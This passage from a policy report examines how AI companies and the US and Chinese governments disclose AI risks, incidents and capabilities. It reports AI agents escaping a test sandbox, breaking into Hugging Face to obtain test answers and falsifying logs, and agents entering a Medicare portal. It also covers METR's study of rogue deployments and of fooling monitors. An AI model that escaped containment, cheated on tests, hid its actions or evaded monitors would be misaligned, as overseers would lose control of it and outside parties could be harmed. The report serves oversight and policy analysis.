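These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has announced its process on time. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Each company hires its own auditor, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their controls. They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An auditor could know a lot about a company's capabilities without having a duty to tell the government or the public.

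### The case for voluntary reporting and the case for compulsion

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that regulation would slow American companies in a race with China. In the order, Trump credited American industry for the country's lead and promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". NIST emphasised that its agreements are flexible enough for it to respond quickly as AI advances. A law that specified tests might be out of date within a year. Companies may also be franker with testers who cannot punish them, as pilots are when they report to NASA.

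SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears, a manager at the software security company Black Duck, who called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. He saw no obvious basis in existing law for forcing companies to submit models. But in 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to order developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. Biden's order concerned information about models, so it does not settle whether a president could demand the models themselves.

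When Anthropic endorsed California's law in 2025, it argued that without a legal duty, companies with increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. A common duty reduces that pressure because each company knows its competitors must report too. It also removes the option of staying silent when results are bad, which is when voluntary reporting is least reliable and most needed.

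Other critics are more concerned about secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework, and one of its staff told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. The AI Now Institute said that, judging by what had leaked, the framework seemed to omit many core concerns about AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Forcing companies to submit models would not by itself satisfy these critics, since the government could still keep every result secret.

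Many members of the Arms Trade Treaty do not file the reports they owe, which shows that a legal duty to report can be weak. But a state authority has more power over a company than treaty members have over one another. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, though that is a small sum for a developer with billions in revenue. The authority also still has to discover that a report is missing or false.

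The state disclosure laws may not last. A bipartisan draft circulated in Congress in June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress overrode the disclosure laws without replacing them, companies in the United States could again decide for themselves what to report.

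## AI companies reporting to one another and to outside evaluators

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave the model's scores on professional and academic exams, including a simulated bar exam on which it placed in about the top 10 per cent. The report omitted the model's size, its training data, and the method, hardware and amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. The two reasons are hard to separate, because instructions for building a model would help both commercial rivals and careless developers. Companies have more reason to publish test scores, which reveal less about how to build a model and attract customers.

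Companies have since begun to publish claims about their rate of progress as well. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported how much of its own research could be done by AI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February | It had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days |
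| Who measured it | Anthropic, using its own models to make the ratings | OpenAI |
| What people still did | Supervised the work | Set the priorities, and stepped in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours |

Both claims could attract investors and recruits. OpenAI was also announcing that it was on schedule to meet its public target of building a research intern by September 2026. Anthropic's figure supported the argument its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made five days earlier that the industry should pace its progress. But the claims also risked inviting regulation, so a company interested only in advertising might have chosen a less alarming subject. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own development led to calls for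 regulation.

Nobody can work out the capability gap between the two companies from these claims. Anthropic reported a share of its work, which depends on how it divides that work into tasks, while OpenAI reported that it had passed a threshold it had defined itself. OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called an excellent sign. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could help outsiders track one company's progress, but they could compare companies only if all of them used the same text and method.

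### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

AI companies also report to one another in private. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as hackers trying to gain access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone build a biological weapon.

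Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in its information sharing, and they may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, tests and threat detection. These limits resemble the rules that let competing airlines pool their flight data, but they are harder to enforce. A company that learns that a rival's model has a new skill cannot forget that the skill is possible, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that knowledge had influenced the company's own research.

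The Frontier Model Forum says that the exchange works. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. But the update does not give the number of reports or name the members who made them, so one member could account for most of the exchange. Its examples are mostly about defending models. Members have less to lose by sharing a jailbreak, which often works on several companies' models, than by revealing what an unreleased model can do.

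The best-documented use of the agreement is against Chinese competitors. In April 2026 unnamed sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI confirmed its part, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, while the other two and the Forum declined to comment. American officials reportedly estimated that unauthorised distillation cost the industry billions of dollars a year in profit. The three companies therefore had a common opponent and stood to gain directly from reporting, and describing a suspicious customer reveals little about a company's own research. Their cooperation against distillation is weak evidence that they would warn one another about a dangerous capability that also gave the company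 holding it a competitive advantage.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models already on the market (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*), so neither had to show its rival anything it had not yet released.

### How antitrust law limits cooperation

American antitrust law can deter companies from exchanging information even when the exchange would be useful. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive this test. But an exchange that included release dates or pricing plans could help competitors coordinate, and a company might avoid even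 a lawful exchange for fear of an expensive investigation or a private lawsuit.

The legal risk grows when companies agree on how to respond to a warning. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability stops work on the model and similar ones. The other developers hear about it and pause too, until they have adequate safeguards. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme:

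| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | They promise to notify one another and pause | Considerable, because a court could treat the pause as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor that it will pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
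| Law | They pause because a law or regulator requires it | None |

Voluntary pauses and legally required pauses carry the least legal risk, but a company that pauses voluntarily has no assurance that its rivals will stop, and a legal requirement needs a government willing to impose one. A shared auditor suits competing companies best, because they could learn that a model had failed without reading one another's test results.

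Felstead suggests that Congress widen a 1993 law that requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary safety pauses. Felstead also suggests copying the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such an exemption for information about "frontier model risk", and its proposal would let the government seek court orders against anticompetitive conduct.

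Regulators could act sooner by issuing guidance. In December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead wants new ones that protect safety research. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before starting it. But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a new administration could change it.

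It is hard to know how much antitrust law limits what companies share. Bloomberg's sources said that uncertainty about the law limited sharing even on distillation, but companies that want an exemption have a reason to emphasise the problem. By September 2026 OpenAI was willing to talk publicly about cooperation. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

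The same companies then planned their own standards body, which would have no government oversight and could open by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body is modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. But a federal agency supervises FINRA, and government supervision has helped protect stock-market rules from antitrust suits. An unsupervised body that told AI companies to delay their models might not have that protection.

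### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested whether a company would report its own failures. Both involved OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In one, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, they gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

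| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI's disclosure | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to Australia |

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then connected the attack to one of its own tests and said so publicly a day later. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

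OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this. The three state laws that Arnold and Llerena examined define a reportable incident in the same way. Most of the categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to produce the deception. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions.

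Other pressures were stronger than the law. After Hugging Face's announcement, investigators and researchers were looking for the source of the attack, so OpenAI could expect someone to trace it to OpenAI eventually. Admitting responsibility quickly was then less damaging than being caught hiding it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least ten days after its discovery to report to Australia. The difference is consistent with a victim's public statement speeding up disclosure, but two cases are too few to establish that it does. OpenAI may also have needed longer to find out what its agents had done months earlier.

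The first disclosure may have encouraged others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says it set off a wave of admissions about similar behaviour. Before July, a company that reported nothing could plausibly have had nothing to report. Once the public knew that agents could escape from tests and attack outsiders, silence became more suspicious, as the theory of unravelling predicts. But political pressure had also grown by then, so it is hard to tell how much each motivated the companies.

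OpenAI's first account was only a summary. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to know to judge the danger, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether it had seen earlier warnings. On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, provided some of the missing detail when it published its own investigation of how the agents had behaved.

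Arnold and Llerena also warn that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that disclose information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If some of the 80 became known because OpenAI reported them, other companies may be less willing to report their own. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous and combined reports. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies cannot test less to avoid finding anything they would have to report.

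### METR's report on four companies

METR had already shown that competitors would give an outsider information they would not give one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents, and about some cases in which agents had misbehaved.

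METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

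This result depended partly on the companies' private information. For example, monitors rely on reading a model's written reasoning, so METR's researchers needed to know whether a model could reason at length without writing it down. To assess this, they used information about the models' architecture, which companies normally keep confidential. They also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained models to make their written reasoning look readable. An outsider would find such a statement hard to check without access to the training.

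In one part of the work, METR could test a company's safeguards directly. A researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

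METR presented its main conclusions for the four companies as a group. This warns the public without ranking the companies, which probably made it easier for them to take part. However, readers of those conclusions cannot tell whether the danger was the same at all four or much greater at one.

The report also addresses the deployment lag, since METR examined models that the companies were already using internally. It argues that periodic assessments of this kind would be more useful than testing each model at its release. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to their models. Refusing payment protects METR from one conflict of interest, but it still depends on the companies for access to conduct further assessments.

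### Evaluators inside the companies

Support grew for giving outsiders continuing access after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

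On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its first arrangement in October, and OpenAI announced its first in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six researchers | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; also METR and Goodfire |
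| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | What each project needs, which may include unreleased models, source code and training data |
| Talking to employees | As colleagues would, except about a few protected subjects | Limited; Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in narrow categories | Public reports; Apollo can also explain the limits on its work |

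Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI gave much the same reasons in 2023. Anthropic therefore chose to show the information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

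Anthropic's protected categories of information are customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This makes it harder for Anthropic to use redactions to hide bad news, although METR cannot reveal what was removed. METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Other evaluators have less, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

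OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

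Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. In an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find things they would otherwise miss. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had begun it voluntarily, but agreed that it did not meet the September pledge.

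However, the companies may not have been entirely free to refuse. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, and it announced them the same week that California sued. Public attention could fade before the first projects end. An assessor that wants to be invited back also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work partly protects readers, because they can see how much OpenAI allowed it to examine.

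The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI assess safety, whereas those in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch for secret racing. METR now works inside both companies and could in principle do both jobs, but the companies would first have to agree on a pace and let METR report on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes disclosure periods before publication, and any such delay would give a racing company more time before its rival found out.

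### Giving rivals access to internal models

Some proponents of slowing the AI race have proposed internal model transparency, which would require a company that starts using a new model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies too. This is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. A company with the best research model can use it to improve all its other models, so rivals without access to it have to build their own or fall behind.

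Suppose such a model costs 30 to build. If only the builder can use it, the resulting lead is worth 50, so the builder gains 20. If rivals can use it too, the lead is worth only 20, and the builder loses 10. Each company would then rather wait and use a model that another company builds. This free riding would slow the race by making each company less willing to pay for the next advance, although free riding is usually a problem for those who want more disclosure.

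Sharing could easily speed rivals up instead. Models that are good at research are also good at commercial programming, and companies sell them. If outside sales brought in 25, the builder would gain 15 even after sharing, so it would still build the model. Every rival would then have the model at once, and those that had been behind would speed up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of competition, narrowing the gap between competitors can also lead them to take fewer precautions, especially when small differences in performance decide the race.

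Sharing unreleased models with other companies would have some clear safety benefits. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and researchers at other companies might have found its dangerous behaviour if they could have tested it. Access would also remove much of the deployment lag. But each additional company with access would be another place where a spy could steal the model or an employee could misuse it. The danger would be greatest for models with few safeguards, which also most need outside testing.

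Companies are unlikely to share their best models voluntarily. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff used Anthropic's programming tools, even though Claude was already on sale to the public. A legal duty to share would overcome this reluctance, but a company could still offer rivals a weakened version, charge a very high price or hide a newer model. A regulator would therefore need to know which models the company's own researchers were using. If the duty applied only in the United States, foreign companies could keep their models private and might gain from any slowdown among American companies.

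A narrower rule could give only outside evaluators and rivals' safety teams access to the model, and bar them from using it for other research. This would reduce the risk of theft and keep much of the benefit of independent testing. But it would do little to discourage racing, because the builder could still use the model to speed up its own research while its competitors could not.

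## The United States and China on AI incidents and capabilities

The US government can press all American AI companies to report, but no higher authority can press the United States or China to do so, and both want to lead in AI. Even so, in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks about AI and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. By early December, neither had published any rules for the channel.

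### What the two governments agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026).

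The leaders confirmed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington that week, but their governments described it differently. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China has kept the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

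In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing.

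Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was more cautious. It said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

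The AI dialogue was a separate meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. No public account of it seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

### Incidents, testing methods and capabilities

The two governments could exchange three kinds of information, and the public record covers them very unevenly.

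| What a government could share | What it gives away | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | One failure, and hints about the system that failed | Both governments announced a channel |
| Testing methods | What its developers worry about, and what their tests can miss | Bessent expected an exchange, but China's summary did not mention one |
| Actual capability | Its position in the race | Neither government has announced any exchange |

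A state usually gives away the least when it reports an incident. The report covers a single event, which the rival may have noticed already, and the state can leave out most of the technical detail.

A testing method is useful for every later model, so sharing one gives the rival a more lasting benefit. The rival also learns what the sender knows how to look for, and may infer what the sender would overlook. Some tests can help developers build the dangerous skill they measure. For example, a set of realistic hacking problems is also good training material. But the sender benefits if the rival's models become safer, since an accident in either country could harm both.

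Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), suggested subjects for technical exchanges, including how to assess the risk of losing control of a model, how to build test environments that can contain one, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A Chinese government framework lists similar concerns about models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework is guidance and not law.

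A state gives up the most when it discloses its actual capabilities, because that information affects almost every other decision its rival makes, including how fast to develop AI and how much to spend. Rivals can already get some of this information without permission. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so American government testers could examine DeepSeek's models in 2025 without the company's help. The information that remains hidden is mostly about unreleased models and the computing power behind them, which each government would most want to protect.

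Which disclosure reveals more can depend on how detailed each one is. General advice on containing a model may reveal less than a full technical report on how one escaped.

### From an incident to a warning

If an AI agent at an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the company would have to notice and tell its own government before the United States could warn China. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

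Neither country has a complete system for reporting AI incidents. California requires developers to report some serious incidents to the state, but notifying the federal government is voluntary. China requires network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but its binding rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer services to the public, so they may not cover an agent that misbehaves during internal research.

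Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Applied to actual and imagined incidents, these two tests give different answers:

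| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which is based in New York | Report | Probably no report |
| OpenAI's agents enter an Australian Medicare portal | No report | Probably no report |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Report | Report |
| A model evades its monitors but never leaves the laboratory | No report | No report |

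The last case might give the earliest warning of a danger to both countries, but neither test would require a government to report it. A broader threshold would include such cases but also make each government reveal more about unreleased models.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A government is unlikely to use the channel to admit its own attack, so for deliberate attacks the channel would mainly help it report attacks by criminals or deny responsibility.

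The third step is telling the rival. Triolo suggested that both sides would need technical staff for this, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes. The governments have not said who will staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning should do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless both agree on the criteria for a warning and how to respond to one.

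A channel also helps only if the other side answers. China cut off direct military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Finally, Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe the warning. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States attacked the hospital deliberately. They think the United States would report a real accident 90 per cent of the time, and would falsely call a deliberate attack an accident 60 per cent of the time once China had found the agent. A warning that arrives after the discovery lowers their estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only to about 14 per cent.

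An attacker has much less reason to reveal an intrusion that the victim has not found, so a quick warning is more credible than a late one. For illustration, if Chinese officials think an attacker would reveal such an intrusion 10 per cent of the time, an early warning reduces their estimate to about 3 per cent. A clever attacker might still reveal a minor intrusion to make a larger one look innocent. The sender can add network addresses and times that the recipient can check against its own records.

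The incidents of 2026 suggest that quick warnings will be difficult. OpenAI took about a week to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack and about two months to discover their role in the Medicare case. A government cannot send an early warning if the company responsible does not yet know what its agents have done.

Even a short notice would reveal something about the sender's systems. VOA, citing Reuters, described nearly 700 agents breaking into Hugging Face and falsifying logs to try to hide their activity. If the US government had sent China that description before it became public, China would have learned that American models could work together in large numbers and try to hide what they did, and that a leading American company could fail to contain them. Naming the method of entry would help the victim fix the flaw, but might also help a hostile government exploit it elsewhere.

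The sender could limit this by reporting only the time, the networks affected and how to stop the agent. Such a notice would help the victim but do little to show that the intrusion was an accident, because the best evidence for that is how and why the agent escaped. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful during tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how both sides protected sensitive information.

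If a criminal in another country downloads the published weights of a Chinese model and uses them for an attack, the developer and the Chinese government may not know about it. But most incidents in private laboratories may occur in the United States, because most of the leading developers are there. An equal duty to report could therefore make the United States reveal more than China.

Silence on the channel will also be hard to interpret. New START set dates for its data exchanges, but an incident channel has no schedule, so silence could mean that nothing has happened, that a company has not noticed an incident, or that its government has decided not to report one.

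### Who is ahead, and what it would cost to say so

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the relationship might not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit.

American leaders openly want to stay ahead in AI. At the Shenzhen summit of Pacific countries, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view will hesitate to share anything that might help China catch up, even if sharing it would also make Chinese systems safer.

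Beijing could see a limit on AI development as an attempt to keep China in second place. When Amodei called for pacing in September, he also proposed measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing would probably judge such a proposal by its effects on competition as well as safety. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's argument by warning against threat narratives and "vicious competition", but took no position on any particular way of pacing.

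The two sides have no common measure of the gap. According to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. But benchmark scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks, and they exclude unreleased models. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. Both claims could be true, because a developer with weaker chips can produce a strong model if it uses them efficiently or copies from others. Better information would not necessarily make the race safer, since rivals who know they are close may take fewer precautions.

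The dispute over chips gives China a reason to hide its computing power. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If China declared where its computing power came from, Washington would know what to cut off next. Declaring a strong new capability could also backfire, because American officials might take it as proof that the controls were too weak.

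American companies have a similar worry about copying. Shortly before the September summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. An American company would have to consider whether Chinese experts testing its unreleased model might distill it too.

Distrust also affects how each side sees the talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington to support the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little in them.

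Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, according to the United Daily News. Officials who handle both subjects can bargain across them, but a dispute over chips could also stop the exchange on AI. So far both governments have avoided that. China threatened countermeasures and said the November controls violated the leaders' understandings, but a week after the controls it extended its pause on restricting exports of several critical minerals.

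### Confidence-building measures for military AI

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to reduce suspicion about military AI, but few would require a state to disclose what its systems can do. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for large AI models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, records the workshop's proposals. The table lists them alongside later government statements.

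| Measure | What a participant would reveal | Does it reveal capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines (2023 workshop) | Its account of a crisis | Only if it chooses to |
| Incident sharing (2023 workshop) | Failures and their causes | Indirectly |
| System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results (2023 workshop) | Results for the models they cover | Yes |
| Joint attacks on models to find weaknesses, and crisis exercises (2023 workshop) | How a model or an official responds | Partly |
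| Shared data and tests (2023 workshop) | Methods of checking safety | Very little |
| Marking AI-made content (2023 workshop) | The origin of a text or image | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons (US–China, 2024) | A stated policy | No |
| Human involvement in major military operations (US–China, 2026) | A stated policy, by the American account | No |

System cards would disclose the most, but AI companies publish them mainly for products they want to sell. Armed forces have no customers to reassure, and a card listing the conditions under which a weapon fails would help an enemy defeat that weapon.

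Wider international efforts have focused on principles. Under a declaration the United States launched in 2023, governments should test military AI properly and train the people who use it. In February 2026, only about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a document on responsible military use of AI, and neither the United States nor China did. The UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI in December 2024, and a year later it called for informal discussions in Geneva during 2026. These efforts encourage states to share policies and good practice but do not oblige them to report what their military systems can do.

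The agreement Bessent described is just as hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments have not said which operations count as major, or whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. An outside observer usually cannot tell whether a person or a computer chose a target. A government could also change the software afterwards without any visible sign.

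The US and Chinese militaries have older confidence-building measures (CBMs) for ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that they held talks in November, in Washington on crisis communication and in Shanghai on safety at sea and in the air. Both crews see a near-collision between ships, so each government can compare the other's account with its own, but only one side knows when a military AI system fails inside a laboratory. Progress is slow even on maritime and air safety, which is the easier subject. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was unfinished and that divisions within the Trump administration had delayed it.

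James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and was quoted by China Daily, did not think arms control was a suitable model for AI yet. He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. He preferred to begin with standards, principles and guidelines. These would be easier to agree on because they require less information, but they would also give each side less evidence of what the other was doing.

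### Unofficial expert talks

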